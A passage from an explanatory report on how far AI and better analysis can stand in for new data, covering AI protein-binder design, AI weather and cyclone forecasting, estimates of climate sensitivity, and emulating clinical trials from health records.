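The failures were on unusual proteins. One target, BBF-14, does not exist in nature, and only three designs bound to it, none very tightly. None of 90 designs was confirmed to bind to maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to. After 90 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a laboratory might find a binder by testing a few hundred more designs. The results were also hard to predict from the models' general ability. Opus 4.8 designed working binders for TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation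 and the target of the drug Humira, while the generally more capable Mythos Preview produced none.

The design programs depend on the same archive of measured structures as AlphaFold, so this success draws on five decades of laboratory work as well as on better reasoning. Adaptyv Bio wants to connect such models to automated laboratories so that the models learn from each round of results instead of relying on "a static dataset". Finding a binder is also only the first step in making a medicine. Researchers still have to find out whether it reaches the right tissue, whether the immune system attacks it and whether blocking the target helps patients, and the archive of protein structures has no data on these questions.

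## Weather and climate: one record, two questions

Meteorologists have an archive comparable to the one used to train AlphaFold. It describes the whole atmosphere, hour by hour, over many decades, and AI models trained on it now forecast most weather better than the best physical simulations. Climate scientists can use the same archive, but they still can't say whether doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 2.5 °C or by 4 °C.

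### A record built partly from theory

The archive, ERA5, is the main example of a weather reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather made by fitting a physical model to old observations. The intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces it. *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026) describes ERA5 as hourly, with grid points a quarter of a degree apart. That spacing is about 28 kilometres at the equator and gives roughly a million points for each height in the atmosphere.

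Instruments cover only a small part of that grid in any given hour. ECMWF fills the gaps by combining the observations with a short forecast from its physical model. It uses the same method to find the starting point for its daily forecasts, as its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains. If the forecast temperature at a weather station is 10 °C, the thermometer there reads 12 °C, and the two have errors of similar size, the best estimate is 11 °C. The model then carries the correction downwind to places with no instruments. Much of ERA5 is therefore inferred from the laws of physics and measurements made elsewhere.

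Most AI weather models learn a single task from this record. They receive the state of the atmosphere, x, at time t and predict the state a short time later, which Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write as

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)),

where NN is a neural network and Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. During training, a program compares each prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the network to reduce the error. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, the network takes its own output as its next input, forty times in all. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from the years 1979 to 2015, which contain about 54,000 six-hour steps.

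Meteorologists long doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone. The obvious method is to find a past day that resembles today and see what happened next, but the whole atmosphere almost never repeats itself. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that data-driven forecasting would need about 10³⁰ years of records. A neural network can learn to forecast from forty years of records because it doesn't need the whole atmosphere to repeat. What the air over Spain does in the next six hours depends mostly on the air within about a thousand kilometres, and a weather front over Japan follows the same rules. Each global map therefore contains more than a hundred partly separate training examples.

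The physics inside ERA5 may also have helped. ECMWF is testing how well a network can forecast without it, using AI-DOP, a model that learns from observations alone. AI-DOP starts its forecasts from the latest 30 hours of measurements and needs no physical model to fill the gaps. It produced skilful forecasts several days ahead in tests on past weather, so a network can evidently learn to forecast without the equations. ECMWF now runs a prototype every day, using only some of the available observations. However, ECMWF still begins training its main AI ensemble with ERA5.

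### How good the forecasts are

In 2025 ECMWF put two AI models into daily use. One makes a single forecast, and the other makes an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that shows how uncertain the outcome is. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that the AI models' errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of ECMWF's physical model. For rain and snow the improvement is about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) puts the single forecast's overall advantage at 12 to 24 hours. The AI ensemble improves some scores by as much as 25%, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter #185*, but does worse high in the atmosphere.

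The AI models and the physical model start from the same estimate of today's weather, so this advantage comes from better use of existing observations. This is a clear case of intelligence substituting for new data, and forecasters can check it every day.

Average error can make an AI model look better than it is, though. Suppose a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to hit either of two towns. A forecaster who picks one town has a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half (1 for the missed storm and 1 for the false alarm), for an average of 1. Forecasting a storm of strength 0.5 in both towns always gives an error of 0.5. This blurred forecast scores better, even though a half-strength storm never hits both towns. In *WP-MIP*, a comparison of models from weather services around the world, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) found that AI models make very accurate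 ten-day forecasts but smooth the weather in this physically unrealistic way. Some services now use an AI forecast to steer the large-scale pattern in a physical model, which then supplies the local detail.

Average errors are also a poor measure of how well a model forecasts rare events. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked only at moments when a place broke its record for heat, cold or wind. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each grid point separately. ECMWF's physical model had smaller errors on records than GraphCast and two other leading AI models at almost every forecast range, although most of the AI models were better on average. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the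 most extreme value in their training data. These AI models date from 2022 and 2023 and were designed to make single forecasts, so the study does not show how well newer ensembles handle records.

Newer ensembles predict the tracks of tropical cyclones well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared Google DeepMind's FGN with ECMWF's physical ensemble on 41 cyclones from 2025. FGN gave better probabilities for a cyclone's position in about 90% of cases, but it underestimated the strongest winds, partly because ERA5 itself makes cyclone winds too weak. The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones, another AI model, got around this flaw by training it on a database of past cyclone observations as well as on gridded weather. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the model predicted the track, strength and size of storms from 2023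 to 2025 a day or more further ahead than leading operational models.

### Hiding the strongest storms

A cyclone can also be stronger than any in the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can extrapolate to such a storm by training it without strong storms and then testing it on them. They used FourCastNet, an early AI model that takes little compute to train, and the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained another version after removing a quarter of the data at random but keeping the strong storms.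 They trained each version five times from different random starting values to see how much the results varied by chance.

The researchers tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in all of which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals in ERA5. The versions trained on strong storms forecast the drop in pressure fairly well, but forecasts from the version trained without them barely went below 980. Even when started from a storm that was already very strong, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast that Hurricane Lee in 2023 would be a moderate Category 3 storm, but Lee became a Category 5. Yet it was as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

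Sun and colleagues also trained versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These did much better on the missing basin's storms. The version without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as the fully trained one on 3 of the 13 storms there. Learning from the other basins therefore made up for some, but not all, of the missing data.

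The version of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical cyclones was still trained on many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help it predict strong tropical cyclones. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive those storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned in one region to another if the same mechanism operated in both. GraphCast may have done something similar in 2024, when it predicted unprecedented rain in Dubai well. As Zhang and colleagues note, the rain may have resembled past extremes in other regions.

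Physical models can extrapolate better because the equations for air and heat apply to strong storms as well as weak ones. The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather, and Sun and colleagues say that other extremes might be easier to learn from mild examples. They also suggest adding synthetic storms to the training data. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show one way to make them. They took Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which had moved north over the Atlantic, and searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would make it a worse storm. In their weather model, the altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American east coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Such storms are useful as training data only if the model that produces them represents strong storms correctly,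 so Sun and colleagues prefer to generate them with physical models.

### The limit set by chaos

Forecasters never know the current state of the atmosphere exactly, and chaos amplifies the errors in their estimates. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues reported that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), this was the origin of the idea that useful forecasts could reach about two weeks ahead.

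If errors always doubled at the same rate, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit, at a rising price. In 1969 Edward Lorenz described a worse possibility, which meteorologists now call the butterfly effect. A thundercloud changes within an hour and a large storm system over days, so errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. They then spread to larger features. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 2,500 kilometres across to features of 5,000 kilometres, and that each halving of the size cuts the time to 63% of what it was, as one standard theory of turbulence implies. Even an infinitely small error then reaches the largest features after

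5 / (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days.

If someone measured the whole atmosphere perfectly down to features of 5 kilometres, measuring smaller features as well would let them predict the weather only about three hours further ahead.

Weather forecasts have not yet reached the limit of predictability. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's errors in starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other simulations, the limit is about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Better observations could therefore add some days to useful forecasts.

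Vonich and Hakim claim that the limit is much further off. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 GraphCast forecasts for 2020 until each forecast matched the weather of the following two weeks. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. A smaller set of forecasts, adjusted using 32 days of later weather, kept some skill for 33 days and practically useful skill for 27.5 days.

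No forecaster could make these adjustments, because they depend on knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also compensate for faults in GraphCast more than they correct errors in the starting conditions. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, about four days into the forecast. That smaller gain is better evidence of what more accurate observations could achieve.

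GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for this question. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that current AI weather models show no butterfly effect: tiny errors grow no faster than larger ones. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest features of the weather. The networks learn how those features affect the large-scale pattern on average without having to simulate them, and so avoid their rapidly growing errors. The version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. When the researchers ran the version with one-hour steps continuously, tiny errors grew fast, much as in a physical model, and useful forecasts lasted only 2.0 days.

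This explains how a network can make better forecasts while representing less of the atmosphere. It also weakens the case for month-long forecasts, since a model without a butterfly effect can't show how strongly the effect limits prediction of the real atmosphere.

Beyond about two weeks, forecasters mostly predict averages, such as whether a week will be warmer than usual. The ocean helps them because it changes slowly and influences the air above it. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, December 2026) describes ECMWF's experimental AI forecasts of this kind, which extend to six weeks.

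### One warming instead of 50,000 steps

Climate scientists ask how averages change over decades and centuries, so the butterfly effect is not their main obstacle. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will be warmer there than January. The most important unknown is equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the globe warms after a doubling of carbon dioxide, once the oceans have finished warming in response.

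Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that, among the Earth sciences, AI has advanced furthest in weather forecasting, thanks to decades of reanalysis and satellite data. It has made less progress in climate modelling, where the future states to be predicted lie outside any existing training data. The record also provides far fewer examples for climate than for weather. Forty years of the ERA5 reanalysis contain about 58,000 six-hour steps but only one episode of global warming, during which several causes of warming and cooling changed together.

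To estimate sensitivity from that one episode, scientists use the Earth's energy budget:

ECS = F₂ₓ · ΔT / (ΔF − ΔN).

ECS is the equilibrium climate sensitivity, and ΔT is the warming so far. ΔF is the total forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other causes would produce if the temperature stayed the same. F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide alone. ΔN is the part of the total forcing that warming has not yet offset. Because of it, the Earth still takes in more energy than it sends back to space, and most of the extra energy goes into the oceans. ΔF − ΔN is therefore the part that warming has offset, and dividing it by ΔT gives the amount each degree of warming has offset.

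The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published values for all four terms in 2021. Between the late nineteenth century and 2006 to 2019, the Earth warmed by about 1.03 °C, the forcing rose by 2.20 watts per square metre, and the imbalance rose by 0.59. The forcing from doubled carbon dioxide is 3.93 watts per square metre. Each degree of warming offset (2.20 − 0.59)/1.03 = 1.56 watts per square metre, so the sensitivity is 3.93/1.56, or about 2.5 °C.

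The least certain figure is the forcing from aerosols, tiny particles that come largely from burning coal and oil. They cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter. The IPCC put their forcing for the years around 2010 at −1.3 watts per square metre, with a range from −2.0 to −0.6. If the true value is −0.6, the total forcing is about 2.9 instead of 2.2, and the sensitivity is 3.93 × 1.03/(2.9 − 0.59), or 1.8 °C. If it is −2.0, the total forcing is about 1.5 and the sensitivity is 4.4 °C. The other terms affect the result less.

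| Term that varies | IPCC range | Resulting sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Warming so far | 0.83 to 1.23 °C | 2.0 to 3.0 °C |
| Energy imbalance | 0.24 to 0.94 W/m² | 2.1 to 3.2 °C |
| Aerosol forcing | −0.6 to −2.0 W/m² | 1.8 to 4.4 °C |

A sensitive Earth with strong aerosol cooling and a less sensitive one with weak aerosol cooling would thus have warmed by the same amount. Like the effect of the food supplement, the sensitivity cannot be determined from these figures alone, and more accurate thermometers would not help much.

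In a climate model, scientists can isolate the effect of aerosols by rerunning history with aerosols as the only cause of change. They first suddenly quadruple the model's carbon dioxide to work out how much energy each degree of warming offsets. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) describes how they then rearrange the energy budget to calculate the aerosol forcing. Scientists can't run these experiments on the real Earth, and they can't go back to measure how bright the clouds were before industrialization, which is the baseline they would need.

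Accidents sometimes provide a substitute. In 2014 a volcano in Iceland released huge amounts of sulphur into fairly clean air for months. Researchers who first examined the clouds found smaller droplets but little other change. In 2022 Ying Chen and colleagues used a machine-learning model to predict what the clouds would have looked like at the time without the eruption. Actual cloud cover was about 10% higher than the model predicted. Better reasoning had found a large effect in an event already on record, though one eruption in Iceland is weak evidence about the whole planet.

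The formula also assumes that each future degree of warming will offset as much energy as each past one, when it will probably offset less. So far the western tropical Pacific has warmed more than the eastern part, a pattern that favours bright low clouds over the cooler eastern water. If the east catches up, some of these clouds will disappear. The IPCC estimated that each degree will then offset about 0.5 watts less, which raises the result from 2.5 to 3.93/1.06 = 3.7 °C. At the upper end of the IPCC's range for this correction, 1.0 watts, the result is 7 °C. The historical record is therefore good evidence against a very low sensitivity but weak evidence of how high it could be.

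### How the estimate narrowed

In 1979 a committee under Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The committee relied mainly on two teams' climate models, which gave warming of about 2 and 4 °C, and widened the range by half a degree at each end. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013, after 34 more years of research.

In 2020 Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues published a narrower range, with a two-in-three chance that the true value lay between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) explains that the IPCC combined evidence from individual climate processes, such as changes in clouds, with evidence from the warming since the nineteenth century and from much older climates.

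Combining lines of evidence helps if each has different weaknesses. Past climates are especially useful because factory aerosols did not affect them. At the height of the last ice age, the Earth was about 5 °C colder than before industrialisation, with a forcing of very roughly −8 watts per square metre from lower carbon dioxide, large ice sheets and other causes. The simple formula gives a sensitivity of 3.93 × 5/8, or about 2.5 °C. These figures are rough, and an icy Earth may respond differently from a warm one, but they would be hard to reconcile with a sensitivity of 7 °C.

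In *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025) write that the likely range of climate sensitivity has not narrowed significantly since 1979. That seems too harsh, since its width has fallen from 3 °C to 1.5 °C. But the 1979 committee did not attach an exact probability to its range, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable.

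Sherwood and his colleagues made no new measurements, but they could not have done this work in 1979. Scientists had not yet measured the carbon dioxide in ice-age air trapped in polar ice. The current satellite record of the Earth's energy budget began in 2000, and robotic floats have measured upper-ocean heat worldwide only since the 2000s. Most of these data existed by 2013, when the range was still as wide as in 1979. The main advances after that were better studies of clouds, the discovery that the pattern of warming had made sensitivity look too low, and a careful statistical combination of all the evidence. Much of the final narrowing therefore came from reasoning, and better reasoners might have achieved it several years sooner.

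### Shortcuts through climate models

Climate models differ in their sensitivity, mostly because they represent clouds differently. Some researchers use these differences to estimate the Earth's sensitivity, a method they call emergent constraints. They look for a feature of today's climate that correlates with sensitivity across a few dozen models, then measure that feature on the real Earth and infer the sensitivity from it. If this worked, scientists could estimate sensitivity from present-day observations instead of waiting a century to see how much the Earth warms.

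In one of the best examples, Alex Hall and Xin Qu showed in 2006 that climate models in which spring warmth melts more snow, exposing dark ground that absorbs more sunlight, also lose more snow under global warming. The relation held in later generations of models, probably because the same process drives both the seasonal and the long-term loss.

Constraints on climate sensitivity itself have fared worse. In 2020 Manuel Schlund and colleagues applied eleven published constraints to the newest generation of models, and most of the correlations became much weaker. The new models also had a wider range of sensitivities, from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous generation.

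Chance probably explains some of the failures. With 30 independent models, an unrelated quantity has a 1% chance of a correlation with sensitivity stronger than about 0.46, so a researcher who tries 1,000 such quantities should expect about ten correlations this strong by luck. Models also share computer code and ideas, so 30 of them may provide only as much evidence as 15 independent ones. An unrelated quantity would then have a 1% chance of a correlation stronger than about 0.64, which would look convincing on a graph.

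Other correlations were real but depended on how one generation of models happened to differ. If the models disagree mainly about tropical clouds, a feature that reflects how each model treats those clouds will predict the model's climate sensitivity. If developers later change how they represent clouds over the Southern Ocean, as many did, the models' sensitivities will also differ for reasons unrelated to that feature. An emergent constraint rests on the assumption that the real Earth differs from the models only in the ways they differ from one another, and adding more models of the same kind doesn't test this.

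### What satellites and more years could add

Since 2000, satellites have measured both the sunlight the Earth reflects and the heat it sends into space, and the imbalance between incoming and outgoing energy has roughly doubled. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared these trends with those in climate models. Models with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C failed to reproduce them, especially when the researchers looked at sunlight and heat separately. This result supports the IPCC's lower bound with a new kind of measurement, but it relies on a relation across models, so it has some of the weaknesses of an emergent constraint.

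James Hansen, whose climate model supplied one of the two estimates behind the 1979 range, reached a more alarming conclusion with his colleagues in 2025, putting the sensitivity at about 4.5 °C. They argue that aerosols had been hiding more warming than the IPCC thinks, and they point to the extra sunlight the Earth has absorbed since 2020, when new rules cut the sulphur in ships' fuel. Most climate scientists consider their estimate too high. The disagreement is again largely about aerosols, because warming itself could also have increased the absorbed sunlight by thinning the clouds. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* names two further obstacles in its title, both affecting studies that drive a climate model with prescribed sea temperatures.

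Bauer and colleagues estimated how much waiting for more data would narrow the uncertainty in climate sensitivity. They set the sensitivity in a simple climate model, used the model to simulate future records of global temperature and ocean heat, and then tried to recover the sensitivity from those records. With a true value of 3 °C, the records from 2020 to 2050 narrowed the 90% probability range by 42%. Falling aerosol emissions help because aerosol cooling then hides less of the effect of carbon dioxide.

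More data would help less if climate sensitivity is high. With a true value of about 5 °C, the range was still 2.9 °C wide in 2100, and the central estimate was off by about 16%. Much of the extra warming in a sensitive world comes from the slow response of the deep ocean, which can take more than two hundred years, so a record that ends in 2100 contains little of it. The researchers had more success with the transient climate response, a measure of short-term warming defined as the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The records to 2050 narrowed its range by more than half, whatever the true value.

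The range for warming in 2100 shrank from 1.6 °C to about 0.5 °C when the true sensitivity was 3 °C. People planning sea walls or farms for this century may therefore have a fairly precise estimate of that warming by 2050, even if the final equilibrium warming remains uncertain. Bauer and colleagues gave their simulated scientists only global temperature and ocean heat to work with. Real scientists can also study clouds, satellite measurements and ancient climates, any of which could narrow the range sooner.

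## Health records in place of a clinical trial

Unlike climate scientists, doctors can give a treatment to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. But a large clinical trial takes years, is expensive and is sometimes unethical. Hospitals, insurers and long-running surveys have already recorded what happened to many millions of patients who took one treatment or another. If analysts could get a trial's answer from those records, doctors would not have to wait for new data.

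Health records are hard to use in place of a trial because doctors choose treatments for reasons that often affect the outcome. For example, surgeons prefer to operate on patients who are fit enough to survive the operation, and those patients would probably have lived longer than other patients even without surgery. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatment at random, so any differences between the groups in fitness, income or other confounders, including those nobody has thought of, are due to chance.

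Analysts of records try to get the same result by adjustment, which means comparing treated and untreated patients who are alike in factors such as age, weight and blood pressure. As in the food supplement example, this works only for recorded factors. Suppose treated patients are less frail in a way the records do not show, and this alone raises their survival by 3 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each group, the estimate will be about 3 points too high, with a margin of error of about 4 points. With 100,000 in each group, it will still be about 3 points too high, but the margin will be only 0.4, so the analyst will wrongly rule out the true effect. A more flexible model would not help, because it can only make better use of the factors in the records.

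Analyses of cancer registries can differ widely from trial results even when they include far more patients. *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Kumar, Guss and colleagues, 2020) compared 141 cancer trials with imitations of them that used the National Cancer Database, a large American registry. The registry analyses had 1.34 million patients and the trials had 85,118, but even after adjustment the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.26. The adjusted analyses missed or reversed the result in 19 of the 49 trials in which one treatment clearly improved survival. Random error in the trials explains some of the disagreement, since half of them had fewer than about 400 patients. But the registry also lacked laboratory results and any measure of patients' general fitness, which cancer doctors consider when they choose a treatment.

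### Hormones and the heart

Hormone therapy after the menopause is the best-known case of health records leading to the wrong conclusion. Doctors prescribed it for hot flushes and other symptoms, and US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. Many doctors also thought it protected the heart. In 1998 researchers who pooled the observational studies found 34% less coronary heart disease among women who took oestrogen combined with progestin than among women who did not. According to *Getting It Right*, when the US government funded a trial, some critics called it a waste of money, or even unethical because half of the women would miss a known benefit.

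That trial, part of the Women's Health Initiative, randomly assigned 16,608 women to the combined hormones or a placebo. NEJM Clinician reported that the National Institutes of Health stopped it in July 2002, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, because the hormones had raised the risk of breast cancer too much. Women on hormones also had 29% more coronary heart disease, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 63%. The final analysis, published in 2003, put the increase at 24%.

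Women who chose hormones were leaner, better educated and less likely to smoke, so they probably had healthier hearts to begin with. This confounding seemed the obvious explanation for the earlier studies' results. But researchers on the Nurses' Health Study, which sends questionnaires to tens of thousands of American nurses every two years, had adjusted for all of these factors and many more. As late as 2006 they still found a hazard ratio of 0.68 for current users compared with women who had never used hormones, meaning that current users developed the disease at a 32% lower rate.

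In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) used the same nurses' data but made a different comparison. They used target trial emulation: they described the randomised trial that would answer the question, then imitated each part of it using the records.

The imaginary trial would admit women past menopause who had no history of heart disease and had not taken hormones for the past two years. It would assign each woman either to start hormones or not to start them. Follow-up would begin at time zero, when a woman was eligible and either started hormones or did not. It would end when she developed heart disease, died or left the study, or in June 2000, whichever came first. Because the questionnaires came every two years, the researchers could imitate a new trial at each one. A woman who remained eligible could enter several of these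 trials, and the researchers allowed for the repetition when they calculated the margin of error. They kept each woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped hormones, as the real trial had done, and adjusted for differences between the groups at time zero.

The earlier comparison could never have been a trial, because nobody can assign a woman to have already taken hormones for five years, or know at the start that she will never take them. Including women who were already taking hormones matters because the hormones did most of their damage early. Suppose that 1,000 women start hormones and 1,000 similar women do not. In the first two years, 15 of the hormone users and 10 of the others develop heart disease. In the next four years, 18 and 20 do. Over all six years, the hormone users have 33 cases and the others have 30, so the hormone users have 10% more. A study that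 enrols women who have already taken hormones for two years counts only the 18 and the 20, and finds 10% fewer cases among hormone users. It misses the women whom hormones harmed most, because they developed heart disease before it began. Epidemiologists call this prevalent-user bias.

| Comparison | Hazard ratio for heart disease | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses: current users and never-users | 0.68 | |
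| Nurses: starters and non-starters, whole follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78 to 1.18 |
| Nurses: starters and non-starters, first two years | 1.42 | 0.92 to 2.20 |
| Women's Health Initiative trial, final analysis | 1.24 | 1.00 to 1.54 |

The trial's hazard ratio was 82% higher than the original estimate from the nurses but only 29% higher than the new one. Chance could explain the remaining gap, but Hernán and colleagues attribute most of it to two real differences between the studies. The nurses were followed for longer, and they typically started hormones sooner after menopause, when the risk may be lower. In the Harvard lecture *Target Trial Emulation*, Mittleman (2026) compares the original estimate of 0.68 with the figure of 1.42 to show what the method achieved. That exaggerates the change, because 1.42 covers only the first two years.

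Better analysis of old data corrected an error that more data of the same kind had not. Pooling many observational studies had only made the wrong answer look more certain, because most of them made the same faulty comparison. The nurses' records ended two years before the trial stopped, so a good enough analyst could have used them to find, before the trial stopped, that the supposed protection was doubtful. But Hernán and his colleagues already had the trial's result, so they knew to look for an early rise in risk. Without it, they would have had an interval from 0.78 to 1.18 for the whole follow-up, which suggests that hormones do little for the heart but does not establish harm.

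### Patients who cannot die

Mistakes about time zero are common. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias of this kind.

Another such mistake creates "immortal time". Suppose an analyst compares lung cancer patients who have surgery within six months of diagnosis with patients who do not. Anyone who has surgery in month five must have survived until then, while a patient who dies in month two while waiting for the operation counts as a death without surgery. Surgery will therefore appear to prolong life even if it does nothing. One remedy is to copy each patient into both groups on the day of diagnosis and remove a copy once the patient's treatment no longer fits its group. The patients removed from a group may differ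 from those who stay, so the analyst gives extra weight to the remaining patients who most resemble the removed ones.

Such corrections can have a large effect. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, as if the treatment nearly halved the death rate. When the researchers imitated a trial properly, they got 1.12, which was compatible with the real trial's result. Analysts could correct many published studies this way without data from new patients.

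### Thirty-two trials in insurance claims

Target trial emulation removes errors of design, but it cannot adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded. To find out how often it gets the right answer anyway, a Harvard team tried to reproduce drug trials in a project called RCT-DUPLICATE. Wang and Schneeweiss reported the results in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. The team picked 32 trials whose treatments and outcomes appear in insurance claims, and registered a plan for each before comparing any outcomes. They then searched three American claims databases for people starting either of the two drugs being compared. Using more than 100 recorded characteristics, they matched each person on one drug with someone on the other who had been about as likely to receive the first drug.

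The correlation between the database results and the trial results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team had been able to imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. About two thirds of the database estimates fell within the matching trial's 95% interval, rising to 88% for the closely imitated trials. Even an exact repeat of a trial with the same number of patients would do so only about 83% of the time.

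Some individual results show how much the matching did.

| Trial | Treatment | Database, before matching | Database, after matching | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | liraglutide for diabetes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| EMPA-REG | empagliflozin for diabetes | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| HORIZON-PFT | zoledronic acid for osteoporosis | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| PARADIGM-HF | sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
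| IMPACT | three-drug inhaler for lung disease | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

In the two diabetes trials, differences between the patients accounted for more than half of the drug's apparent benefit, and matching removed most of the error. Matching failed for PARADIGM-HF and IMPACT. PARADIGM-HF admitted only patients who had first shown they could tolerate both drugs, a condition that claims data cannot reproduce. In IMPACT, many patients were already using three drugs, and those assigned to a two-drug inhaler had to give one up. In ordinary practice, doctors usually add a third drug because a patient is getting worse. The database analysis and the trial therefore measured somewhat different effects, and the database patients on three drugs were probably sicker in ways the claims did not show.

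### Knowing in advance

Health records can replace a clinical trial only if researchers can tell beforehand that the records will give the right answer. RCT-DUPLICATE gives limited evidence of this, because the team saw the results before deciding which trials counted as closely imitated. The team completed only two emulations before the trial results were available. For CAROLINA, a diabetes trial, the database gave a hazard ratio of 0.91 and the trial 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, a trial of prostate cancer drugs, the figures were 1.35 and 1.28. Both predictions were good, but PRONOUNCE was a weak test because its confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

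Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs that met criteria for close imitation adapted from RCT-DUPLICATE. Close imitation therefore predicts agreement in a wider set of trials too, although 29 of the pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE itself. On average the emulations were neither too favourable nor too unfavourable, but the result for a single drug, which is what a doctor needs, could still be wrong in either direction.

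Individual features of a trial predicted much less. An earlier analysis of RCT-DUPLICATE had traced most of the disagreement to three features: treatment that began in hospital, patients who had to stop an existing drug on entering the trial, and drugs that take a long time to work. In the larger collection, only the slow-acting drugs clearly mattered, and the best statistical model explained about 10% of the variation in agreement. Chance probably accounted for more than half of that variation, but most of the rest is still unexplained. Actual agreement may also be worse than the published studies show. In nearly all cases the researchers could look up the trial's result before they began, only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, and some failures may never have been published.

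Researchers can still look for signs of confounding. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, suggest checking an outcome that the treatment should not affect. If women on hormones also have less pneumonia, for example, they were probably healthier from the start. Another check is to emulate a trial in which current users either continue or stop. If both starting and stopping appear to protect the heart, at least one of the comparisons must be biased. Hernán and Robins also warn that confounding tends to be worse when a drug is compared with no treatment than when it is compared with another drug, since patients who need a drug already have a good deal in common. Passing these checks makes an emulation more credible but cannot prove that no confounder remains.

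### Emulation by AI

AI can now do much of the work of emulating a trial. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Mayo Clinic that turns a written trial protocol into programs that select the right patients from hospital databases. This is difficult because one table may record that a doctor ordered a drug and another that a nurse gave it, and a program that uses the wrong table will still run. In three complex artificial databases, the system selected exactly the right patients in 137 of 144 attempts, after receiving one clarification about each study. It never succeeded when it was given only a description of how the tables were organised, without instructions on how hospital staff use them. A rival system, adapted for the largest database, ran without errors in 41 of 48 attempts but was completely correct in only one.

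Li and colleagues tested whether the system builds the study its users asked for, not whether the study's answer matches a trial's. Easier emulation will produce more wrong answers as well as more right ones wherever the records lack an important confounder. But it would also allow a much better test of the method. Researchers could emulate hundreds of ongoing trials, publish the predictions, and count how many turn out to be right.

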